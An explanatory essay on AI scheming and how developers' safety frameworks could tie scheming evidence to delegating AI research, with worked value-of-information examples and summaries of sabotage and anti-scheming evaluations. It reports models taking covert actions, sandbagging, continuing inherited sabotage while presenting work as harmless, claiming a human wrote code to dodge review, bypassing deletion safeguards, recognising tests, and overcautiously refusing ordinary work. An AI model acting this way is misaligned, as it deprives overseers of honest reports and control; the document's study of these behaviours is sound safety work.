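# Rules fixed in advance that link evidence of AI scheming to the delegation of AI research in developers' safety frameworks

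## Scheming, delegated AI research and safety frameworks

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, publish policies, called safety frameworks, that state which properties of a model call for which safeguards. These companies also delegate a growing amount of AI research to their own models, including research on whether the next model is safe. If a company finds signs of scheming in a model that does this research, its framework may or may not require the company to take the work away from that model.

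### What counts as scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as a combination of covertness and misalignment. A system is covert if it conceals its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it, and misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers or deployers want. An agent that ignores an instruction and then reports that it complied meets the definition. An agent that ignores the instruction openly is misaligned but is not scheming, because it hides nothing.

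*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) used the word more narrowly, for a model that understands how it is trained and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Training alters a model that scores badly, so a model with a goal its developers would reject has a reason to score well, because the goal may then survive until the model can act on it. Carlsmith compared this to a prisoner in a re-education camp who shouts the slogans to escape the treatment that would make him believe them. His personal estimate was that ordinary training methods have about a 25 per cent chance of producing scheming of this kind in a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its own situation. He knew of no case that had arisen naturally.

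The wider definition also includes cruder, shorter-lived deception, such as a coding agent hiding a forbidden workaround. Evidence of scheming in this wider sense is therefore not necessarily evidence of the long-term strategy that Carlsmith described.

### Capability, propensity and incidents

Capability evidence concerns what a model can do under favourable conditions. Testers typically give the model a goal that conflicts with its developer's wishes, tell it enough about its situation to make concealment useful, and observe what it does. As *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) points out, a model can scheme only if it has the capability, so a trustworthy finding that a model lacks it would rule out scheming by that model. Finding that a model can scheme is much weaker evidence about whether it does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report the criticism that some experiments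 push models into playing an evil AI, and so reveal little about what they do unprompted.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. To test it, evaluators have to avoid giving the model a goal and see whether it pursues one of its own. In 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* still called this kind of evidence preliminary. Propensity to scheme is also hard to measure because, as Carlsmith stressed, a schemer behaves well on tests of its motives, so an honest model and a competent schemer would both produce a clean result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this problem worse.

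Evidence from real use avoids the artificiality of laboratory tests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions that users had posted on X. In some incidents, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files and users lost important work, but the researchers found no catastrophic incidents. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

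The count of 698 covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes misalignment without concealment, so it is not a count of scheming. It is also not a rate, since the number of posts depends on how many people run these systems and how many share what they see. The transcripts also leave a gap for delegated research, because they come from members of the public, and what a model does inside the company that built it shows up mainly in that company's own logs.

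### Research delegation

Research delegation means giving AI systems research or engineering work on AI itself, inside the company that builds them. The tasks carry different risks. An engineer may ask a model to fix a bug in training code, or to run experiments overnight and write up the results. A model may also write training examples for the next model, grade that model's answers, build tests for dangerous behaviour, or read another model's transcripts for signs of such behaviour. People may check every line of the work or read only the summary.

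There is a serious safety case for delegating AI research to AI systems. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to aim to get a very large amount of good cognitive work from early, roughly human-level systems. He had in mind work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose output people cannot fully check). A company that refused all such help would have to solve these problems with human researchers alone.

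Delegated AI research also gives a scheming model its best opportunities. Carlsmith's "scariest form of scheming" is a model that actively undermines alignment and security efforts while still under human control, and a research model can do this in two ways.

A scheming model that does AI research can affect how its successors turn out. If it writes training data or the code that assigns rewards, it could pass on its own goals or leave in place a flaw that a diligent researcher would have removed. This can count as scheming even if the model doesn't expect to benefit itself, because Carlsmith's definition includes seeking power for other AIs.

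A scheming model can also affect the evidence a developer uses to judge the model's successor. It can make a safety test too easy when designing it, or let failures through when grading it. When a model deceives a customer, the developer can still investigate and retrain it. Sabotaged research damages the tools for doing so, and it may look like an ordinary failed experiment.

A company need not end delegation at the first sign of scheming. It could instead give the model narrower tasks or check its work more closely. Carlsmith argued that even a schemer can do useful work if the company controls the model's options well enough, and that active sabotage would probably lower a model's performance. His condition was that monitoring and security stay strong relative to the models, which becomes harder to verify once models do much of the monitoring.

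### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea became public in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been advising developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. Anthropic (2023) put its first such policy into effect on 19 September and credited the approach to ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. METR published its general proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later.

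METR hoped to win over people who thought AI could soon be extremely dangerous and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule that stops development if testers find dangerous capabilities and lets it continue if they do not. METR also said that the ability to automate AI research might require protections far beyond any then available, and suggested that a policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely in that case.

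Anthropic listed autonomous AI research among its early guesses at what would mark a higher level of danger. Its speculative sketch of the matching safeguards included an "affirmative case" that its models would not strategically undermine safety measures. Under this sketch, a model's ability to do AI research would trigger the safeguards, and the company would then have to provide evidence about scheming.

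On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

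The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation;
- state what it will do when a model meets them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
- assign responsibility for carrying this out;
- explain publicly any change of approach.

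The commitments are voluntary. They let each company define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting of use, and they do not specifically address scheming or models that do AI research.

### How an if-then commitment works

The core rule of these policies is conditional. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky gave the standard explanation in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He was not a neutral observer, having helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He now works on Anthropic's policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile of him.

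In his worked example, the developer first picks a "tripwire", a capability that calls for new protections. Here, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer then commits to ensuring that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. A developer that cannot provide these protections should not deploy the model or even store it.

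Developers cannot easily tell when a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and a laboratory and count how many built a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these very probably cannot help a novice build a weapon. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective computing power and to set its tests to trigger with a sixfold margin.

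This reasoning applies poorly to scheming. Failure on an easy test is informative only if the model is trying to pass, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that a misaligned model might conceal its capabilities. The reasoning fails entirely for propensity, because good behaviour under mild temptation is weak evidence of good behaviour under strong temptation.

METR and Karnofsky, in his Carnegie Endowment paper, both said that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run. Both also allowed for escape clauses in case less careful competitors pressed ahead. METR said that a company invoking such a clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

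### Six parts of a decision rule

A commitment can sound strict but be too vague to determine when it applies. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since met that condition or come close. That may be right, but the rule sets no threshold for how serious the behaviour must be, so a single staged demonstration would trigger it just as a pattern of sabotage in live work would.

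A decision rule links a trigger to an action and has six parts: the evidence the developer consults, the level that sets off the trigger, the required action, the uses of the model that the action covers, the person or body that decides, and the procedure for changing the rule. Most of these correspond to METR's five components of a good policy, which are limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. None of the five is specifically about the uses covered, although METR's example of a model with bioweapons capabilities also covered internal use. This part is decisive for delegated research because a company can withhold a model from the public and still have it write training code.

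Under one hypothetical company's rule, a separate testing team gives the company's research model 200 realistic research tasks each month, each with an opportunity to alter a safety test unnoticed. If the model alters a test and conceals the change in three or more tasks, the company must stop using it within two days to write, run or grade safety tests or to change code that trains other models. The suspension lasts until the model has stayed below the three-task limit for two monthly rounds. The head of safety decides whether the model has reached the limit. Only the board can change the rule, with 30 days' public notice, and no change applies to a model already under suspension.

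| Part | In the invented rule | What the company could do if this part were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence consulted | Monthly round of 200 tasks | Choose whichever test gives the more convenient answer |
| Trigger level | Three concealed alterations | Call any result acceptable |
| Required action | Suspension within two days | Answer a bad result with more study |
| Uses covered | Safety tests and training code | Delay public release and leave the research model at work |
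| Who decides | Head of safety | Leave the judgement to the team that depends on the model |
| How the rule can change | Board decision, 30 days' notice, no effect on current suspensions | Raise the limit once a model reaches it |

Under this rule, five concealed alterations lead to suspension and one does not. The test is worth running because its result can change the decision. The limit also determines how often the company will err. If the tasks are independent, a model that tampers with 3 per cent of them would reach the limit in about 94 rounds out of 100, and a model that tampers with 0.5 per cent would reach it in about 8.

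Those figures hold only if the model behaves in the test as it does at work. A model that recognised the tasks and left the safety tests alone would pass every month. The rule also counts only evidence from the monthly round, so real tampering that an engineer found in the company's logs would not trigger it. The company could add such incidents as a second trigger, but it would then be acting only after some harm. Or it could switch to a capability threshold and suspend any model *able* to alter a test without reviewers noticing. That version would not depend on catching a model tampering, but a model could still hide its ability, and the company would lose the help of honest models as well as schemers.

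## When a trigger fixed in advance makes scheming research matter

A developer can learn a great deal about whether its research model schemes without changing what it does. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. If no possible result of a study would change the developer's decision, this value is zero, however accurate the study is.

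### A worked example

Suppose a lab must decide whether to delegate AI research to a new model. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Delegating to an honest model is worth +1. Delegating to a schemer is worth −20, because it may corrupt the next model or the tests of that model's safety. Restricting the model to work that people fully check is worth 0 either way. Before any testing, the lab estimates a 10 per cent chance that the model is a schemer.

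If p is the chance that the model is scheming, the expected value of delegation is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20, or 1 − 21p. This is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the expected value is −1.1, so a lab with no further evidence should restrict the model.

Now suppose the lab has a test that catches 80 per cent of schemers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be schemers and 900 would be honest. The test would flag 80 of the schemers and 90 of the honest models, and pass the other 20 schemers and 810 honest models. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being a schemer, or 2.4 per cent, which is low enough for the lab to delegate research to it. A flag raises the chance from 10 per cent to 47 per cent.

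If the lab delegates only on a clean result, it gains 810 from the honest models and loses 400 to the schemers that passed, for an average gain of 0.41 per model. Restricting every model would earn 0, so the test is worth 0.41 per model to this lab. A perfect test would be worth 0.9.

A lab that delegates regardless of the test result expects −1.1 with or without the test. The test is as accurate as before, but it has no value to this lab. It might still be useful to others, such as a regulator who could act on a published result.

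A rule that follows the test can also lead to a bad decision if the test is weak. If the test catches only 40 per cent of schemers, 60 schemers pass along with the 810 honest models, and a model with a clean result has a 6.9 per cent chance of being a schemer. Delegating on a clean result then has an expected value of −0.39, which is better than ignoring the test but worse than restricting every model. If the false alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, a test has to catch about 60 per cent of schemers before a clean result justifies delegation.

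| What the lab does | Expected value if the test catches 80% | Expected value if the test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Always restricts | 0 | 0 |
| Always delegates | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Delegates only on a clean result | +0.41 | −0.39 |

The lab's starting estimate of the chance that a model is scheming also matters, because the better test can change a sensible decision only if that estimate is between about 0.6 and 18 per cent. Below that range, even a flagged model is likely enough to be honest that delegation is worthwhile. Above it, even a model that passes the test is too likely to be scheming. Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent, which he gave for a narrower kind of scheming in more advanced models, would fall above the range.

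Within the range, either a pass or a flag can change the decision. If the chance of scheming is 10 per cent before the test, the lab starts by restricting the model, and a pass allows it to delegate. At 2 per cent, the lab would delegate without a test, but a flag should stop it because the chance of scheming rises to 14 per cent. The test is worth about 0.22 in this case.

### Why commit before the result is in

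This calculation does not require a trigger fixed in advance, because a lab that always acted on its own best estimates could wait for the result and then decide. The case for committing early is that a real lab is likely to make a worse decision after the result arrives than it would have made beforehand.

One reason is commercial pressure. By the time a test flags the model, the lab may have planned its year around the model's work, and a competitor may be close to a release. In the example, the lab would delegate to a flagged model only if it counted the harm from a schemer as about 1 instead of 20, or the benefit of an honest model as about 18 instead of 1. Distortions that large are plausible because much of the harm from sabotaged safety research would come later and fall on people outside the company, while a month's delay would hurt the company immediately. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches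 its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Another reason to set the limit in advance is that evidence of scheming is usually ambiguous. The test may have been unrealistic, the model may have misunderstood the task, or the grader may have misread the transcript. In the example, 90 of the 170 flagged models are honest, so a manager who calls a flag "probably a false alarm" is right. Delegating would still be a mistake, because a 47 per cent chance of scheming is about ten times the break-even level. The lab that started at 2 per cent is the most tempted to explain the flag away. If it does, it returns to its original estimate, delegates, and gets no benefit from the test. Setting the limit in advance makes the lab decide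 what would justify dismissing a flag before one appears.

Economists Kydland and Prescott made a more formal argument for rules in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment can end up worse off than one who is bound by a rule. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, its best option is to pay for dams and levees to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses. If they knew the government would never build the dams, they would live somewhere else.

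Their main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expect. If a government keeps trying to surprise people with higher inflation, they come to expect it, and the country gets higher inflation with no fall in unemployment. This work opened up a field of research and, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, earned them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

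An AI lab is only partly like Kydland and Prescott's policymaker. They said that the problem they had found "is not due to myopia". Their policymaker considers the whole future and still does badly, because other people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later. A lab that overrides a test because a launch is near may be short-sighted, in which case their theorem isn't needed to explain why a rule would help it.

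Their argument does apply to the lab's own staff. If engineers expect the lab to keep using its research model whatever the tests find, they have little reason to maintain a way of working without it. If a test then flags the model, restricting it disrupts the lab's work much more than it had to, and keeping it may actually be the best option left. Engineers who believed the lab would follow a rule fixed in advance would have a reason to maintain a fallback.

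A trigger fixed in advance may be needed even when the evidence of scheming is dramatic. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on reducing risks from powerful AI. Consistently Candid's *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control* summarises his view that nobody should feel confident that seeing an AI try to escape would persuade labs to stop using it.

One can reply that developers do sometimes act on alarming incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their work in 2026, and that a lab might sensibly keep using the model under much tighter control instead of withdrawing it. But if Shlegeris is right, a rule fixed in advance is more valuable, since evidence alone may not be enough to make a lab act. A lab is also less likely to obey a voluntary rule, because the pressures that would lead it to dismiss an escape attempt would also push it to change the rule.

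### Karnofsky's case for tripwires

Holden Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments in a series of papers in late 2024. He disclosed in them that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Much of Karnofsky's argument in the first Carnegie Endowment paper concerned preparation. A stated tripwire gives the people who design tests a definite question to answer: whether a model is close to the capability the tripwire describes. A company that estimates when it will reach the tripwire can also work out how many people it has to hire now to have the safeguards ready. Karnofsky cited Anthropic's statement that several of its teams, including security and interpretability, had greatly increased their hiring for this reason. He also hoped that companies would start competing on safeguards if they could not release powerful models without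 them. A developer could get these benefits without having to pause, as long as its staff took the rule seriously enough to plan around it.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for choosing tripwires. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm, and the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The description should be concrete enough to guide the design of tests. The potential damage should be very high, and Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of costing more than $10 billion. Finally, the safeguards should be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt a quick and cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without needing a tripwire.

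One of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires was the automation of AI research. A model would reach it if it could do all the tasks of the main capability research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost. AI would also reach it by making progress dramatically faster than in 2022 to 2024, by any mechanism. Karnofsky estimated that the leading teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that such a model could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. Methods of building AI might then change very fast, which could quickly raise the risk that models develop dangerous goals of their own.

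He therefore thought it might be important to have a plan for preventing and detecting "misaligned power-seeking" by the time AI could accelerate its own development in this way. Ideally, a wide consensus of alignment researchers would support the plan. He admitted that the science was young and the risks speculative and highly debatable.

As in Anthropic's 2023 sketch, the model's research ability activates the trigger, and evidence about scheming lets the developer go ahead. The worked example has the same structure when the starting estimate is 10 per cent, because a clean result then lifts a restriction that is already in place. This makes good scheming research worth funding, but only if the developer actually holds back until it has the evidence.

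### Objections to fixing triggers early

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows enough to set the thresholds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but cannot establish an upper bound or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has similarly warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. If developers cannot tell where the danger begins, an if-then rule could amount to what one critic quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* described as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop.

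Karnofsky accepted much of this. He called the early tripwires educated guesses and expected that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. But he argued that since companies were building more powerful models without waiting for a thorough analysis, they should also commit to safeguards without waiting for one. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommended that companies develop safeguards the way they develop products, by releasing early and improving through iteration. Some mistakes would also matter less than feared, because the same safeguard, such as strong security for a model's weights, helps against many different threats.

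He also suggested "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test remains that could show it is safe, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has reached the tripwire. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) also tries to make thresholds more workable, by looking for capabilities that come before the dangerous one.

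These proposals suit tests of capability better than tests of scheming, where making the task harder does not stop a model from hiding its motives. Still, not knowing how accurate a test is remains a poor reason to delegate without a rule. Suppose the lab in the example thinks its test is equally likely to catch 80 per cent or 40 per cent of schemers. Delegating on a clean result is then worth 0.01, barely better than restricting every model. If the lab could first find out which rate is correct, it would use the test if the rate was 80 per cent and restrict the model if it was 40 per cent, for an expected value of about 0.2. Most of the value at this stage therefore comes from research on the test's accuracy.

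A second difficulty is that people start to aim at a test once something depends on it. If a team loses its research model when the model fails the test, the team has a reason to train the model until it passes. The training may remove the scheming, or only the signs that the test detects. Evaluation awareness could also hide those signs without any effort by the team.

Kydland and Prescott, drawing on the work of Robert Lucas, described a related problem in economics. A government bases a policy on an estimate of how people behave, but the policy changes their behaviour, and the estimate no longer holds. In the example, a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 40 per cent would turn an expected gain of 0.41 into a loss of 0.39. The lab would see no warning in the results, because the share of models passing would rise from 83 to 87 per cent.

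A lab can reduce this problem by keeping the test away from the team that trains the model. Karnofsky noted that designers of capability tests often try to keep the tasks and solutions off the public web so that they don't end up in training data. The lab can also periodically re-measure the catch rate, using models it has deliberately trained to scheme. Kydland and Prescott's results are a reason for some caution about relying on such updates. When they simulated a government that kept re-estimating and adjusting its policy, the process usually settled on a policy worse than the best available, and in some cases it never settled.

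Triggers with demanding requirements can also give a company a reason not to look for evidence that they have been met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in 2026 partly on the grounds that it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

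How serious this is depends on what the lab may do before it has a test result. If it may delegate research until a test flags the model, a lab that wants to delegate does best by not testing. If it has to restrict the model until the model passes, it gives up the model's help by not testing. The lab then has a reason to run the test, but also to choose an easy one. A test that every model passes would satisfy the rule and bring the expected value back to −1.1. The rule therefore also has to set a minimum standard for the test, and someone with no stake in the result should run it.

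The hardest objection to answer is that a company can change its rule just when the rule starts to constrain it. After Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, commenters argued about this at length under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post defending the change. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can alter the commitment at any time, and that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure altogether.

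Karnofsky replied that he had always presented these commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* states that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He also thought people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically. His 2024 paper offers support to both sides, since it contains both the promise to delay and the escape clause. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky advocated the 2026 changes and now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake.

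Voluntary rules have a serious problem, which is that a company can loosen its own rule when it binds. Kydland and Prescott's work explains why this is likely to recur. In their models, a policymaker will often want to abandon even the best plan later, without having learned anything new. A company's wish to loosen a rule when it binds is therefore weak evidence that the rule was bad. New facts can justify a change, for example if the company discovers that its test flags far more honest models than it had thought. A useful check is whether the company would have made the same change if its model had passed. Notice periods and board approval can slow a revision and make it more visible, but they cannot prevent it. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a law stops people from building houses on the plain.

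### Research that improves safeguards

Some scheming research can benefit a lab that has no trigger. Suppose a study finds that models tamper with safety tests mostly when they can edit the grading code and the logs in the same session. An engineer can separate the two permissions that week. This research is also valuable because it informs a decision, but engineers make that decision as part of their ordinary work, without taking the model away from the people who depend on it.

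Such research can help a lab as much as obeying a good test. Suppose it leads to cheap safeguards that cut the damage from a schemer from 20 to 5. A lab that delegates regardless of its test results now expects 0.9 − 0.5, or +0.4, instead of −1.1. Obeying the test that catches 80 per cent of schemers would have gained it almost exactly as much. The safeguards also raise the break-even chance of scheming from 4.8 to about 17 per cent, so delegating to a model with a 10 per cent chance of scheming becomes reasonable. The test would still add another 0.31 if the lab were willing to act on it.

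The same study can help a lab improve its monitoring and decide whether to delegate AI research to a model. A lab might have a team play the part of a scheming model and try to slip sabotaged code past the lab's monitoring. Each successful attempt shows engineers a gap they can close. Managers can use the share of attempts caught to help decide whether to delegate at all. Without a rule that ties delegation to that share, the lab may close the gaps but not use the result in its decision to delegate.

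Fixes that take little time or money are the easiest to adopt, as Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires imply. If a study showed that the lab needed people to check every change to its training code, and that this would slow its research by half, the lab would face the same commercial pressure against the safeguard as against restricting the model. It would then again have reason to decide in advance which findings would make it accept the slowdown.

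## What a scheming study can tell a decision-maker

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained versions of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. To see whether this worked, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately underperforming on a test. A covert action may be a single lie with no plan behind it, so the count is only a rough proxy for scheming.

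The researchers used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, but the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions and that its absence increases them, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

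### What OpenAI's rules required

Suppose an OpenAI manager had asked that month whether these figures should keep o3 away from AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in force since April, sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts behaviour close to scheming in a separate list of research categories, with a possible response to each:

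- If a model sandbags, meaning that it performs differently in tests than in real use, OpenAI finds a test method that overcomes this or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.
- If a model can or does undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards suffice has to hold up despite this, but only if the model is High or Critical in one of the three areas.

OpenAI had judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in all three, so the second response did not apply to them. The first did, but it concerns how OpenAI interprets its capability tests, and it could have affected delegation only indirectly, if a cautious upper bound had put a model over a threshold. On the manager's question, OpenAI's framework would have required no action whether the covert action rate was 13 per cent, 0.4 per cent or 60 per cent. OpenAI's leaders could still have restricted o3 at their own discretion.

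A High model would have faced a stricter test, but that test also has no numerical threshold. OpenAI could claim, among other things, that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

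OpenAI could have written a rule that used the study's figures. A limit of 1 per cent, for instance, would have barred the original o3 from research and admitted the retrained version. But the evidence on evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt the retrained version's result. An average over 26 evaluations is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it writes training code or grades a safety test.

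### Testing for sabotage of safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied that setting directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the first round, which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was asked to monitor, change or improve another model, or sometimes itself. The assistant had opportunities to do the job badly in ways that would leave the other model less altered or closer to the assistant's own values.

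The researchers varied four features of the task:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself or simply to improve its mathematics;
- the activity, such as generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research concerned the tested model itself;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

A second AI model played the user and simulated the results of the tested model's actions. An automated grader then flagged possible sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and judged all of those to be false alarms. In most of them, the tested model had given a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

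Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work outright. They objected, for example, that a model should not help to train itself without human approval. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help AISI staff format some text because it described the study's scenarios. These refusals limit what the test can show, since refusing a task is not evidence that the model would have done it without sabotage.

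UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes the second round, which used 297 scenarios where models had to complete whole tasks without human help. The institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It again found no case of a model starting sabotage on its own. The two newest models almost never refused, so the lack of sabotage in their results is more informative than it was in the first round.

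AISI also added a continuation test, in which another model first produced a realistic attempt at sabotage. AISI cut the record off partway through and gave it to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. The tested model could then expose and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Started sabotage itself | Continued sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed when it continued |
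|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage. In most of these, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage in private and presented its work as harmless. UK AISI does not know why it did this so much more often than the other models.

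These results are less direct evidence about delegation than the unprompted tests are, because a model doing delegated research may never inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt. AISI says this could happen where several models share a research environment. It also suggests that models which continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, though it says the relationship is unclear.

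The continuation results would suit a narrower decision than whether to delegate at all. A company that lets one model take over another's unfinished work could reserve that role for models that reliably report what they find. Based on these figures, it would choose Opus 4.7 over Mythos Preview, whatever it believed about either model's long-term goals. By contrast, all four models would have passed the invented rule with 200 monthly tasks if they behaved as they did in the unprompted tests, because that rule counts only tampering that a model begins itself.

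### How much a clean result rules out

A model can show no sabotage in 297 scenarios and still sabotage some real work. Suppose the scenarios are independent trials that represent the real work well, and reviewers would notice any sabotage. A model that sabotages one task in 100 would then have about a 5 per cent chance of sabotaging none of the 297. For a model that sabotages one task in 1,000, the chance is about 74 per cent. If a company gave the second model 10,000 research tasks a month, it could expect about ten acts of sabotage each month.

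Whether ten such acts matter depends on the work. Ten bad bug fixes may do little damage, but one altered safety test could affect the decision to release the next model. A company could therefore decide that the same clean result is enough to delegate routine engineering but not the grading of safety tests.

The calculation also assumes that a model's behaviour in one task is unrelated to its behaviour in the next. A schemer might wait for a rare opportunity when it was confident of escaping notice, in which case running more ordinary scenarios would add very little evidence. Souly and colleagues list this possibility first among the limits of their study.

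Anthropic already uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and assess the alignment of new models. In a study there, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company and tested whether its usual pre-deployment audit would catch them. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

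Three models are too few to establish a catch rate. An audit that caught half of such saboteurs would still find three out of three one time in eight. In the worked example about the value of testing, a test had to catch about 60 per cent of schemers before a clean result justified delegation, and three models are too few to tell that rate from a somewhat lower one. The researchers also did not train their saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The audit therefore gives some assurance against open sabotage, but its catch rate for concealed sabotage is unknown.

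Incidents have also influenced developers' judgements. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) lists an example from the company's own work among the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. The model tried to claim that a person had written its code, in order to avoid a second review. This is concealment during delegated work, even if the model may only have been trying to finish the task.

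Outside tests also depend on access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI was able to test Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. A rule that relied on AISI's results would therefore need to cover cases where there are none. For example, it could bar a new model from safety research until an outside body has tested it.

### When models recognise the test

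Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. They looked for cases where a model said, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and they showed models records of their tests alongside records of real work and asked which was which.

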